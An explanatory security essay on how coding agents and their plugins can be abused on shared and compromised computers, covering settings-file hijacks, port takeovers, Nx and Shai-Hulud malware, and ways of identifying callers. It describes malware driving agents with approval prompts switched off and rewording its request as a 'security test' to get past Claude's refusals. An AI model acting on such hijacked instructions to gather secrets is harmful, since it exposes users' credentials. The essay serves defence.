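A restricted socket protects against web pages because browsers don't let them open one. It can also keep out other accounts without needing a token, which someone might copy into a log or configuration file. To keep out hostile programs running under the user's own account, the server would also have to check which process is calling.

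## What changes when several people use the same computer?

Other accounts are a minor concern on a laptop with one owner, but some computers have many users. Families and laboratories share workstations. A build server compiles and tests code for a whole team. Staff must log in to a jump host to reach a protected network, so its users often include administrators. On a university cluster, hundreds of researchers may submit jobs from the same few login machines. *CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) lists build servers, jump hosts and multi-user workstations among the places where coding agents already run.

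### What the operating system separates

The operating system keeps ordinary accounts apart in some respects and lets them share in others.

| Resource | What another ordinary account can do |
|---|---|
| Private files | Nothing, unless the owner has loosened the permissions |
| Running processes | See that they exist, but not read their memory or stop them |
| Loopback ports | Connect to any port in use, and take any free one |
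| Socket files | Connect if the permissions on the file and its folder allow it |
| A shared temporary folder | Create files, but normally not delete other people's |
| Machine-wide settings | Read them, but not change them if the permissions are right |

This separation only helps if each person has their own account. A build server may run everyone's jobs under a single service account, so the operating system treats the whole team as one user. A job can change the agent's settings in that account's home folder, and the next person's job will load them. The usual remedy is a fresh environment for each job. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, works in a Linux sandbox that disappears when the job ends. The agent has every tool permission in advance and never asks anyone for approval, so safety depends on the sandbox and on what the job can reach from inside it.

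### One person's settings file, another person's commands

On Windows, applications can keep settings for all users in the ProgramData folder. By default, ordinary users can create subfolders there and put files in them. An application that trusts its subfolder therefore has to create it during installation and let only administrators write to it. It can instead use a folder that Windows already protects, such as Program Files.

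Kalendarov and colleagues work for Cymulate, a security company that sells simulations of such attacks. In June 2026 they reported that four coding agents had done neither: Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The subfolder did not exist after a normal installation, and none of the programs checked who owned the settings file before loading it. The settings could include a hook or, in Codex, a similar command that runs on every turn the agent takes. This let one account run commands as another:

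1. An ordinary user creates the missing subfolder and saves a settings file that names a command.
2. Another person on the machine starts the agent, which loads the file as if an administrator had written it.
3. The chosen event occurs, such as the start of a session, and the agent runs the command under the second person's account without a prompt.
4. The file stays in place, so the same thing happens to everyone who starts the agent later.

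The command runs without involving the model and can use whatever the second person can, including source code, SSH keys and cloud logins. If that person is an administrator, the attacker gains control of the machine.

The attacker also benefits because machine-wide settings can override a user's own. Claude Code users cannot override managed settings, which is why administrators use them, and the flaw let anyone with an account impose them too. In Gemini CLI, according to its configuration guide, the machine-wide file that Kalendarov and colleagues tested holds defaults, which personal and project settings override. Their statement that machine-wide files take precedence over personal ones in all four tools is therefore too general. Even so, an attacker's defaults would still apply to a Gemini CLI user who has no conflicting setting.

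The table gives the position when Cymulate published the study on 17 June.

| Tool | Reported | What the file could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5 January 2026 | Run a command when a session starts | Fixed |
| Cursor | 12 January 2026 | Run a command when the user sends a prompt, even in a session already open | No formal reply after five months |
| Codex CLI | 16 February 2026 | Run a command on every turn, switch off the sandbox and remove all approval prompts | Reproduced the flaw, then marked the report unresolved with no fix promised |
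| Gemini CLI | No date given | Run a command when a session starts | "This will be addressed as a documentation update" |

Anthropic moved managed settings from the ProgramData folder to Program Files. Organisations that had deployed settings to the old folder had to move them, so Anthropic emailed the affected customers beforehand. Cymulate tested the fix and confirmed it worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-35603* (2026), the public record of the Claude Code flaw, lists every version before 2.1.75 as affected.

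OSV's advisory *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx* (2026), published on 17 April, rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 (high) under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, but 5.4 (medium) under version 4. The newer version has a separate field for conditions that must already hold on the target machine. Here, the attacker needs a Windows computer with several users, and someone else has to start Claude Code after the file is in place. Cymulate's summary says the attack needs no user interaction, which is true only in that the victim does nothing unusual.

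Both scores describe the same flaw, but how people use the machine is a better guide to how serious it is. On a jump host where administrators run coding agents, the missing check could expose the whole network behind the host. On a laptop with one account, it usually gives a hostile program no access it didn't already have. The flaw may still matter to a careful owner who works in an ordinary account and sometimes starts the agent from an administrator account.

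### Have the other vendors fixed it?

It is unclear whether Cursor, OpenAI or Google has fixed the flaw since June. In September 2026, Cursor's *Hooks* still listed a ProgramData location for machine-wide hooks and left customers to manage those files. Cursor could have added an ownership check without changing the location, but the documentation doesn't mention one. For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* listed a ProgramData location for administrators' requirements in early June, before the study came out, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI did next.

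Google's documentation for Gemini CLI also still gave the old location in August. Its enterprise guide tells administrators to protect the system settings file from changes by users, but that advice was already there in November 2025, so it isn't the update Google promised. Documentation is a weak remedy for this flaw. The danger is greatest on machines where no administrator has set up Gemini CLI, because the subfolder is missing there. Nobody has a reason to read the enterprise guide for such a machine.

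Gemini CLI already checks write permissions for a different set of files. Administrators can store approval rules in a policy folder, and Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* explains that, to prevent privilege escalation, the program checks who can write to that folder. On Windows, it ignores the folder if ordinary users have write access. On Linux and macOS, the folder must belong to root, and nobody else may have write access. The Windows policy folder is in the same ProgramData subfolder as the defaults file that Cymulate tested. Google's developers therefore knew of the risk and had a defence against it, which makes a documentation update harder to justify as the whole response.

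GitHub's Copilot CLI, which Cymulate did not test, has a similar gap in its documentation. It reads machine-wide hooks from ProgramData on Windows and from a system folder on Linux and macOS, where GitHub requires root ownership. For Windows, GitHub states that users cannot modify the files but describes no check that would enforce this, though one may exist. Copilot CLI can also read hooks from a policy area of the Windows registry that normally only administrators can change, which avoids the problem.

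Different fixes suit different products. Moving the settings to a protected folder is the simplest to reason about, but it breaks existing deployments. Creating the subfolder at installation works only if the installer has administrator rights, and developers often install coding agents just for themselves. Checking the file's owner and permissions each time the program loads it avoids both problems and also detects a folder that an attacker created before the software was installed.

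Until vendors add such a check, Kalendarov and colleagues advise administrators to create and restrict the subfolders on every Windows machine. Administrators should first check that nobody has already created them, because the owner of a Windows folder can normally change its permissions back. The researchers also recommend an alert when an ordinary user creates a settings file there, and advise against running coding agents from administrator accounts.

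### A port that someone else has taken

A loopback port has no owner, unlike a file. Any account can start a server on a free port, except the low-numbered ones that some systems reserve for administrators. A familiar port number therefore doesn't guarantee whose program will answer when a client connects.

A plugin can act on the wrong person's files even without an attacker. Suppose two colleagues run the same plugin on one workstation, and it always uses the same port. The second copy can't start its server because the first is already using the port. The second person's client may then connect to the first person's server, and if that server doesn't authenticate callers, it will carry out the second person's requests with the first person's files and logins.

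An attacker can deliberately take over the port that an agent uses to reach its browser. OpenClaw can control Chrome through a debugging connection on loopback. Before version 2026.2.22, it checked whether Chrome was answering by sending a request that contained the gateway's authentication token. A program that controlled the port could capture the token and use it to log in to the gateway, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-22174* (2026), which rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10.

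OSV describes the attacker only as a local process. Since ports aren't reserved for particular accounts, the process could presumably run under an account other than the victim's, as long as it took the port before Chrome did. It wouldn't need access to the victim's files. A long random token would have stopped the password guessing in the February 2026 OpenClaw takeover, but it doesn't help when the software sends the token to the attacker.

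The design error was to send a secret before checking who was listening. Testing whether a port responds requires no secret. A client that must authenticate can use a challenge-response protocol, in which each side proves it has the secret without sending it. An impostor that receives this proof cannot simply reuse it later, as it could a bearer token. Administrators of Linux machines can also give each user's jobs a private loopback network, as containers usually do, so that programs in other accounts cannot reach the port or take it.

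### Socket files and temporary files

Unlike a port, a socket file has an owner. On Linux, a program can connect only if it has write permission on the socket file and can pass through the folders above it. Developers lose this protection if they let every account write to the file, perhaps to fix a connection error, which makes the socket as open as a loopback port. They can also lose it by putting the socket in a shared temporary folder under a predictable name. Another account may then create a socket with that name first and receive the client's requests.

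A plugin can avoid both problems by keeping its socket in a folder that only its user can enter. The server and client can also check each other's peer credentials, so that the server rejects clients from other accounts and the client sends nothing to a server running under the wrong account.

Temporary files pose an older version of the same risk. Suppose a plugin running as Alice saves query results under a predictable name in a folder that everyone can write to. If the file's permissions are loose, Bob can read the results. Bob could also create a symbolic link, a file that points to another path, under that name beforehand and point it to a document of Alice's that he isn't allowed to change. If the plugin follows the link, it uses Alice's authority to overwrite the document, much as Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing records.

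Operating systems have made it harder for one user to attack another through a shared temporary folder. Most Linux distributions now block programs, by default, from following another user's links in such a folder, and macOS and Windows normally give each user a separate one. A plugin can protect itself by creating temporary files with unpredictable names and private permissions, and by not opening a file that already exists.

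In February 2026, an automated code reviewer warned that a proposed change to how Gemini CLI saves approval rules could let someone predict the names of temporary files and plant links in a shared directory (GitHub, 2026). The comment is weak evidence of a real flaw, because Gemini CLI keeps each user's rules in their home folder. If the temporary files were there too, another user could not normally have planted links there.

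### Several people steering one agent

Separate accounts offer no protection when people share the agent. For example, a team can connect OpenClaw to a chat channel and give it tasks there. The agent's tools run with the permissions its operator gave them, whoever sent the message. An intern without access to the payroll folder may therefore be able to get its contents by asking the agent, if the agent has access.

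OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the usual failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Each gateway has one trust boundary, which may contain a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw does not support sharing a gateway among people who may be hostile to one another. They need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

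Several defaults follow from this rule:

- An agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read, search and message every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. A sandboxed agent can reach fewer sessions, but other agents can still read its transcripts.
- In the standard setup for one operator, the agent runs shell commands on the host without approval prompts.
- Anyone who can change the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator.

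An OpenClaw owner can restrict access between sessions and give teammates named roles with different powers. OpenClaw describes these roles as an aid to collaboration that does not isolate users from each other. It describes approval prompts for commands the same way. Session keys select a conversation but don't authorise anyone. The maintainers close reports that assume hostile users share a host or configuration, and they don't consider the default access between sessions a vulnerability by itself.

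This policy has a good technical basis. An agent that can run any command under one account can normally open every file that account owns, including the stored transcripts. Someone could then easily get around a per-person permission inside the application by asking the agent to read the files directly. The model may also combine text from several people in one conversation, and it cannot reliably keep their permissions separate. The separation between operating system accounts has been tested for decades, so it is better for developers to direct people to it than to offer a weaker substitute that looks equally strong.

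The policy fits less well with how people work. A shared assistant is useful because it remembers what the whole team is doing, and separate gateways remove much of that benefit. Trust within a team also varies by subject. Colleagues may be willing to share source code but not salaries or medical appointments. Trust can also change over time, since a teammate may leave on bad terms, or a thief may take over one person's chat account and gain the use of everything the agent can do. OpenClaw offers named roles for teams, so its developers can expect people to rely on them regardless of what the documentation advises.

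A maintainer who closes a report as unsupported use may never issue an advisory, so an administrator who shares a gateway may never hear of the problem. OpenClaw partly makes up for this with a security audit that warns owners of signs that a gateway crosses a trust boundary, but the audit gives only an informational notice for ordinary settings for several agents.

OpenClaw can reasonably decline to support sharing between hostile users, but that does not justify making every session visible by default. It already has settings that limit an agent to its own sessions. If those were the default, a team that wanted agents to read each other's work would have to turn that access on, and people who shared a gateway without reading the documentation would expose less to one another. The change would not stop a determined colleague with shell access, but it would prevent many accidental disclosures,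 which are more likely among people who mostly trust each other.

Under the policy, developers also remain responsible for the setups they recommend. For example, two people who distrust each other could follow OpenClaw's advice and run separate gateways under separate accounts on one machine, but the token leak could still have let one of them into the other's gateway. The leak was a flaw in a supported setup, and OpenClaw fixed it.

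The vendors of the four coding agents in Cymulate's study have an even weaker case for calling shared machines unsupported, because the agents' machine-wide settings exist to let an administrator control how the agent behaves for everyone else on the computer. A product with that feature has to verify that an administrator wrote the settings.

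## What changes when the computer is already compromised?

Separate accounts keep one person's programs away from another's, but they don't help once malware runs under the user's own account. That malware can read the user's files without an agent, so many developers regard such a computer as beyond protection. But since August 2025, several attackers have used the agents they found on victims' machines or have hidden malware in the agents' settings.

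### The Nx attack

The first well-documented case of malware using AI agents already on the victim's machine began on 26 August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages to npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Developers use Nx to build and test software, and install it about six million times a week.

The project's own account comes from Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*. A flaw in Nx's automated checks on GitHub let an outsider run commands by putting them in the title of a proposed change. The attackers used it to steal the token with which Nx published its packages. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours, and each ran a script as soon as someone installed it:

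1. The script collected environment variables and the victim's access tokens for GitHub and npm.
2. It looked for three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q.
3. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and had it list files that might be worth stealing. In the first version, these included cryptocurrency wallets and private keys.
4. It uploaded what it had gathered to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

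JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) called the attack novel because of the third step. The script used the agents' documented options for skipping permission prompts, so it didn't need to exploit a flaw in them. It ran under the user's account, and the agents treated its request as the user's.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes these agents as confused deputies. Under Gallo's stricter definition they mostly weren't, because the malware already had permission to read the files it used them to find.

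### What the agents found

Wiz, a cloud security company, retrieved leaked data before GitHub disabled the repositories holding it. The leak exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, and Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* draws on over a thousand of these cases.

| Measure | Result in Wiz's sample |
|---|---|
| Victims with at least one of the three agents | About half |
| Victims with Gemini | About 15% |
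| Victims with Amazon Q | 5% |
| Claude interactions that ended in a refusal | Almost a quarter |
| Gemini interactions that failed because of default folder limits | Almost a quarter |
| Cases in which an agent helped to steal data | Under a quarter |
| Files leaked | Over 20,000, from 225 users |
| Valid secrets in those files | Fewer than 100 |

Most victims with an agent had Claude, which refused more often than Gemini. The attacker reworded the instructions during the attack, and Wiz links refusals to one new version that presented the search as a security test.

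Many runs failed for more ordinary reasons. Some victims had run out of model credit or had a broken login. In some cases, Claude required approval before it could run with the option that skips approvals. Some agents searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz doesn't give the denominator for its "under a quarter" figure. It found leaked files in 250 cases, which is just under a quarter of a sample of slightly more than a thousand. If Wiz calculated the figure that way, it counted victims who had no agent, and the success rate among those who had one would be closer to half. That rate would still count runs that stole only Nx's harmless files as successes.

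Wiz's sample also covers only machines where the malware could publish to GitHub. An unknown number of other people ran the malware without leaking anything, and the share of them who had agents may have been higher or lower than in the sample.

The whole leak contained over 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents' file search accounted for at most about one in twenty. Ordinary code stole the GitHub tokens, which the attackers used to do most of the later damage. They made over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although wallets were among the first targets.

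These results are for models from August 2025. A current agent would probably search more competently, but might also recognise the request more often.

### Malware that returns with each session

The Nx malware used an agent once, during installation. In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud began using agents to keep itself running. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* counts over 170 compromised packages from 11 May, on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python code. A separate wave on 19 May hit 317 packages in 22 minutes, according to Armor's *Your AI coding agents aren't on anyone's inventory*.

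The Mini Shai-Hulud worm wrote a hook into Claude Code's project settings, so that each new agent session ran the credential stealer again. It also added a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the project folder. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls this the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through agent sessions. Without showing anything in the terminal, the stealer checked more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations and sent the results to a server disguised as a collector of routine performance data.

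Removing the infected package left both files in place. Backslash Security found that the worm also committed them to every GitHub branch it could reach, so a colleague who had never installed the package could run the malware by opening the project.

Other attackers targeted a wider range of tools. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes Miasma, a worm that connected one malicious program to configuration files for seven tools: Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. Antipov's *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (2026) reports that another npm worm, SANDWORM_MODE, planted a fake MCP server in Claude, Cursor and VS Code. A host application that launches such a server gives it the same inherited rights as any other plugin.

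An attacker may not need to change a setting. In October 2026, the company Forever Security described an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was designed to get Codex to install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports this case and a more serious one in which the plugin itself was malicious.

On 29 October, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's extension marketplace for about 11 hours. Hall (2026) found in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that it installed a persistent backdoor through SSH, the standard system for remote logins. Because editor extensions run with the user's permissions, the backdoor didn't depend on the agent's approval rules. Cursor's notice lists the Windows and macOS builds of two versions as affected, and an Anthropic employee said the company's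 own channels were safe. Hall also found code for Linux, and some bugs on platforms other than macOS.

Matsuoka describes a similar attack on Amazon's agent in July 2025. An attacker got an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of the Amazon Q extension, but a syntax error happened to keep the malicious code from running.

The newest case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Google attributes it to a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, which attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, sets out the steps:

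1. Fake recruiters lured employees to a fake meeting page and persuaded them to run a "diagnostic" script.
2. The attackers moved from there into the company's internal code repositories.
3. They changed Claude Code's project settings so that starting the agent downloaded a backdoor.
4. Anyone who then opened the project in Claude Code infected their own computer.

The group used an ordinary Claude Code feature that lets teams share hooks through a repository. Google doesn't say which type of hook the group used. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) notes that Google described several such intrusions.

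### Did the agents make things worse?

On the evidence so far, agents have done more to make infections harder to remove than to make theft easier. The Nx malware could have searched for files by name without an agent, and ordinary code would have been more reliable. Wiz suggests that an agent makes malware more flexible and may help it evade detection, but also gives it more ways to fail. An attacker can write a sentence describing what to look for, and security software that detects known malicious code may miss it.

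The agents gave the Nx malware almost no added authority on the infected machine. They let it use the victim's paid model account, but it already had access to the files. The malware might have gained more by asking an agent to act through a logged-in browser or an unlocked cloud connection, which it might not have been able to use directly. The Nx figures don't measure how often such an attack would work.

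Persistence is a stronger argument against the agents. Malware has always had other ways to restart, but a hook in a shared repository also reaches other people. An attacker who can only write to the repository gains the ability to run commands as every colleague who opens it in the agent, on computers the attacker had not yet entered.

Agents have added more places to hide malware and more occasions for it to run, but they aren't the only cause of this problem. VS Code tasks and package managers can also run commands from a project's files, and the worms used them too. Someone who can change a repository could also tamper with its build script and wait for a colleague to run it. An agent's hook runs before the colleague has built anything, and reviewers may pay less attention to a settings file than to code.

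Attackers have also begun to imitate agents. Mini Shai-Hulud made unauthorised commits under an author alias containing the name "claude", according to Expel. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE named its GitHub tokens after Microsoft Copilot. Antipov (2026), in *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found an npm worm that could destroy files and whose activity resembled an agent's normal work. On a computer where an agent commits code and calls remote services all day, an investigator has to work out which actions the user wanted.

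It is harder to say how much this disguise delays detection. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations about the Nx leak, and most had not known of it. The main reason has little to do with agents. The leaked repositories were in employees' personal accounts, outside the organisations' logs.

### A clean model doesn't make a clean agent

In August 2026, Matsuoka, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, published an analysis of how someone might hide a dormant instruction in many agents and activate it later. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind up to 5 August, and contrasts it with the Nx attack, in which the attacker changed neither the model nor its memory. An agent with broad access to files can be "commandeered by host malware, scripts, or another local principal", so checking that a model is genuine and well trained isn't enough.

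The analysis gives a way to test whether a restriction would hold. ℛ(ρ, *k*, *e*) is the set of actions an agent can actually carry out. Here ρ is a check enforced independently of the agent, *k* is the agent's credentials and permissions, and *e* is the outside services and data it can act on. If someone reduces the credentials from *k* to *k*′, the set of possible actions can only stay the same or shrink:

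if *k*′ ⊆ *k*, then ℛ(ρ, *k*′, *e*) ⊆ ℛ(ρ, *k*, *e*).

This holds only if every action must pass through ρ. An approval rule in the agent's settings file doesn't meet that condition, because malware under the user's account can edit the file or start the agent with approval prompts switched off. A cloud provider's limit on a token meets it because the provider applies the limit on its own servers.

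Matsuoka reasons from other people's incidents and experiments, and does not measure how often agents come under hostile control. The paper's conclusion about Nx does not depend on that frequency, because the attack shows that hostile control can happen.

The paper recommends process isolation, approval rules that nobody can bypass, and fewer credentials. Isolation helps most if it surrounds the untrusted program. A sandbox around the agent limits what malware can do through the agent, but the malware can still search the user's files directly. If a developer had installed Nx in a container with no agent, no personal files and no GitHub login, the script would have found little to steal.

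### Credentials that expire

More than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories with the leaked Nx secrets, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. Almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. When Wiz published its analysis, over 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid.

A token that expired after an hour would have been useless to anyone who found it the next day. It wouldn't have stopped a worm as fast as the May 2026 wave, which compromised 317 packages in 22 minutes. Malware that is still running can also take each new token as it arrives. Short lifetimes mainly limit what an attacker can do after losing access to the computer, so they work best with tight limits on what each token permits.

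Nx went further and stopped using stored npm tokens to publish. Its build system now authenticates to npm through OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming identity between services, so neither developers' laptops nor the build system holds a long-lived publishing token.

### Approvals that malware cannot give

An approval given on an infected computer is weak evidence that the user consented. Malware may be able to click the button, change the saved rule or skip the prompt, much as LayerX's test extension approved Claude's actions in the browser. Requiring approval stopped some Nx runs, but malware with full access to the account could probably give that approval itself.

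A remote service can require approval from a separate device before it acts. Nx now requires a person to confirm each release with a second factor, which malware that controls only one developer's computer can't provide by itself. The separate device should show what the user is approving, such as the package and version or the payee and amount. If it shows only a request to confirm, malware can wait until the user expects a request and substitute its own action.

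Such approvals are too slow to require for every file an agent reads. They suit actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as publishing software, deleting backups or creating new credentials.

### Logs kept somewhere else

Malware can edit any log that the user's account can edit. Matsuoka recommends recording an agent's proposed actions, the decisions about them and their network destinations in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Malware may still add false entries or stop the agent from reporting, but it can't erase entries the log server has already received.

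The Nx attack left useful traces on other companies' servers. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) tells users to begin by checking GitHub's own log of new repositories. The Nx team noticed the malicious packages because those packages lacked the signed record of origin that its build system normally attaches. npm displayed whether a package had this record but still let people install packages without it.

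### The order of recovery

Matsuoka advises cutting off access before looking for the cause, since this works even if nobody yet knows where the malware is hiding. For one developer's computer, a sensible order is:

1. **Stop the computer and disconnect it.** This ends the malware's use of logged-in sessions on the machine.
2. **Revoke access from a clean device.** Start with credentials that can create other credentials, publish software or change shared repositories. Then revoke cloud logins, SSH keys, browser sessions and the access granted to each plugin. Remove tokens that nobody can account for, even if they are named after a familiar product.
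3. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the remote logs and a copy of the disk before anyone cleans it.
4. **Rebuild from sources the malware could not change.** Include the agent's settings, hooks, MCP servers, extensions and startup instructions. Check every branch of the shared repositories before opening them in an agent.
5. **Issue new credentials last.** Put them only on the rebuilt computer, and restore its access in stages.

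The order of the first two steps matters because some malware reacts to losing access. According to Matsuoka, Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm from November 2025, could destroy files in the user's home folder if it failed to spread or send out data. Revoking the tokens it had stolen or disconnecting the network while it was running might have triggered this. Switching the computer off first avoids that risk but loses any evidence in its memory. If nobody can reach the computer quickly, it is better to revoke the tokens immediately, because an attacker may already be using them elsewhere.

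Model keys are easy to forget in the second step. Most of the valid secrets in the files that the Nx malware stole belonged to AI services and cloud platforms. Cornelißen reports that attackers resell access to other people's models, and that losses exceeded $100,000 a day in some cases Google studied.

Uninstalling or updating a plugin is a poor substitute for the fourth step. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the tampered extension added an SSH key before a newer version replaced it. Replacing the extension would not by itself remove the key. Sometimes the malicious version is not replaced at all. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* traced over 90% of that worm's lingering infections to one editor extension. The registry had withdrawn the malicious version and gone back to an earlier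 one, but editors that already had the malicious version kept it because its version number was higher.

Plain-language instructions need checking too. Matsuoka cites laboratory tests of OpenClaw in which a malicious instruction in a startup file persisted through five restarts in all 90 trials. Filtering dangerous commands could block the immediate damage but leave the instruction in place, where it could take effect if the agent later gained more permissions. Isolated, temporary sandboxes stopped the full infection in those tests.

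### If the attacker is an administrator

An attacker with administrator rights can defeat protections that rely on the computer, including sandboxes, approval prompts and local logs. Running the agent under a separate account might stop malware in the user's account, but it wouldn't stop this attacker.

Limits enforced by remote servers still apply, and log entries already sent off the machine remain intact. But the attacker can act within those limits whenever the user is logged in, and can send false entries to the log server after the compromise. Approval on a separate device remains useful if the device shows the full action and the user reads it there. If the user relies on the computer's description of the request, the attacker can make a harmful action look routine.

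Recovery also becomes harder, because the attacker may have altered the tools used to inspect the system. Deleting the malicious hook or plugin therefore doesn't show that the computer is clean. The owner has to erase the computer, reinstall the operating system from a trusted source, and treat every credential the machine held or used as stolen, including those of its other users.

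## Should approval belong to the user account or to the program?

The approval rules stored by Claude Code, VS Code and Codex describe an action but not its caller. A rule could also identify the caller, either by the account it runs under or by the program itself. User-bound approval lets any program running under the approving user's account use the capability, while program-bound approval allows only a particular program to use it.

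The best evidence on this choice comes from web browsers. In 2024, Chrome on Windows began tying the protection of saved logins to the program instead of the user account, and malware authors have been attacking the new design ever since.

### Approval for the user account

Approval belongs to the user account by default because the operating system already enforces it. A process can't change its account just by claiming to be someone else. If a plugin stores its cloud login in a file that only Alice can read, the kernel stops Bob's programs from reading it, and the plugin's developer doesn't have to write code to check callers.

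Tying approval to the user account also works when nobody is at the keyboard. If Alice schedules a job that asks the plugin for a sales report at 3 a.m., the job runs under her account, so the plugin can accept the request without a prompt. The approval remains valid when she updates the plugin or changes to another host application.

But approval tied to the user account can't distinguish Alice's agent from a game she downloaded yesterday, because both run as Alice. The Data Protection API (DPAPI), a Windows service that encrypts secrets for other programs, has the same limit. Google explains that DPAPI protects stored data from other users of the computer, but not from a malicious application running as the logged-in user, which can use Windows to decrypt the data. The Nx malware was also running as the logged-in user when it started its victims' agents.

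### The installer and the user may be different people

A per-user installation puts the plugin in one person's home folder and usually needs no administrator rights. The same person normally installs the plugin, approves its capabilities and uses it. But any unrestricted program in that account can replace the plugin's files.

In a machine-wide installation, an administrator puts the plugin in a protected folder, where ordinary programs can't change it. Suppose Alice does this on a family computer and selects "always allow" for reading files. When Bob starts the agent, the plugin runs under Bob's account and can read his files. If the plugin applies Alice's choice to every user, she has consented on Bob's behalf.

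If the plugin runs as one background service for the whole machine and uses Alice's cloud login, Bob's requests run with Alice's authority. To prevent this, the service has to check which account each connection comes from and keep a separate login for each person.

Chromium handles a similar problem by basing an administrator's powers on how much of the computer they manage. On a machine that an organisation fully manages, the administrator can effectively see and change everything. If someone signs in to Chrome with a work account on an unmanaged machine, the employer's administrator should control only that browser profile and needs the user's consent for anything outside it.

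The same division would suit plugins on a shared home or laboratory computer. Whoever installs the plugin can make it available and set limits for everyone, but each user should approve access to their own files and logins. An employer that owns and manages the machine has a better claim to approve actions for its staff in advance.

### How a service identifies the calling program

If approval belongs to the program, the service needs reliable evidence of which program is calling. It can check the process number, file path or code signature, but any of these can be misleading.

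Peer credentials on a Unix domain socket include the caller's user and group. According to Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)*, the manual page for a function that reads them, these values are from the moment the caller connected. They are strong evidence of the user because the caller can influence them only by connecting under a different account.

Many systems also report the caller's process number, which is weaker evidence of which program is calling. The operating system reuses these numbers, and a process can replace its program with another while keeping its number. Computest Sector 7's *Don't Talk All at Once!* (2023) describes an attack on macOS that exploits this. A hostile program sends a request and immediately replaces itself with an approved program, so a service that checks after the switch sees the approved program instead of the one that sent the request. *Can one restrict XPC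 communications to only occur between processes*, an older thread on Apple's developer forum, recommends using the process number to look up the caller's signature, so services that followed this advice may be vulnerable.

macOS also has an audit token, which adds a version number that changes when a new program starts. Computest found that even this could identify the wrong process. The researchers arranged for their own program and a system process with root access to send messages over what a macOS service treated as a single connection. The service sometimes judged their request by the system process's identity, and they gained root access. Apple fixed that service in macOS 13.4 but left the underlying design in place, and Computest found the general problem still present in macOS 14.

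On Windows, local programs often communicate through named pipes, which also report the caller's process ID. Forshaw (2019), a researcher at Google Project Zero, found no Microsoft application that used this ID for security. Some applications from other companies did, although a caller could make the pipe report a false ID.

Peer credentials also describe only whoever made the connection, even if another process has since received or inherited the socket.

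A service can check where the caller's program file is on the disk, but an attacker who can write to that folder can put a different program at the expected path. Chromium therefore warns developers to use its path check only for applications in a protected location such as Program Files. Developers often install coding agents in their home folders, where this check would give little protection.

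A code signature lets the operating system verify who published a program and whether anyone has altered it. Unlike a path check, it still works if the program is in the user's home folder. On Windows, services commonly check that a trusted authority has vouched for the caller's signature, according to the security company Synacktiv. On macOS, a service can specify which signature it requires, and the system drops requests from other callers, as a developer learned in *Outgoing XPC message goes through to untrusted Peer*.

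Malware can carry a valid signature. Rogue Authority's *Signed by Microsoft and Mozilla* (2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's Claude, examines malware aimed at Brazilian users. Some of the malware's files had valid signatures under certificates that Microsoft's signing service had issued to a Dutch company, and the malware used a genuine Windows program to load a malicious library. A service should therefore require a particular publisher's signature instead of accepting any valid one.

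Even if the service checks a program's publisher, hostile code injected into an approved program can pass as that program. HackTricks' *macOS XPC Connecting Process Check*, a guide for security testers, recommends several further checks. The service should reject old versions of the approved program, which may have known flaws that let an attacker inject code. It should also require the macOS protections that stop a program from loading outside libraries.

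### Plugins that run inside an interpreter

Many plugins are scripts that run inside a general-purpose interpreter, such as Node or Python. When a plugin runs in Node, the operating system identifies the process as Node, signed by Node's publisher, because the script is only a file that Node reads.

If a service approves Node's signature, it also approves every other script that Node runs, including one from a malicious npm package. The remedy, as with macOS privacy permissions, is to package the plugin as a standalone signed program. But many small developers won't want to maintain signed builds for several operating systems.

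The host application could instead vouch for the script it started. That would work if the host checked the script's contents and an attacker could not change them afterwards. In a per-user installation, an unrestricted program can usually change both the script and the settings that specify which script to run.

A signature also can't distinguish two running copies of the same program. In *Supported public API to prebind a macOS process occurrence*, a developer looks for a way to recognise one particular process and explains why its account, process number and signature are not enough. For example, two copies may share an account and signature. If Alice opens a coding agent and malware starts another copy in the background, a service that checks only the account and signature will accept both.

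### Chrome's move to App-Bound Encryption

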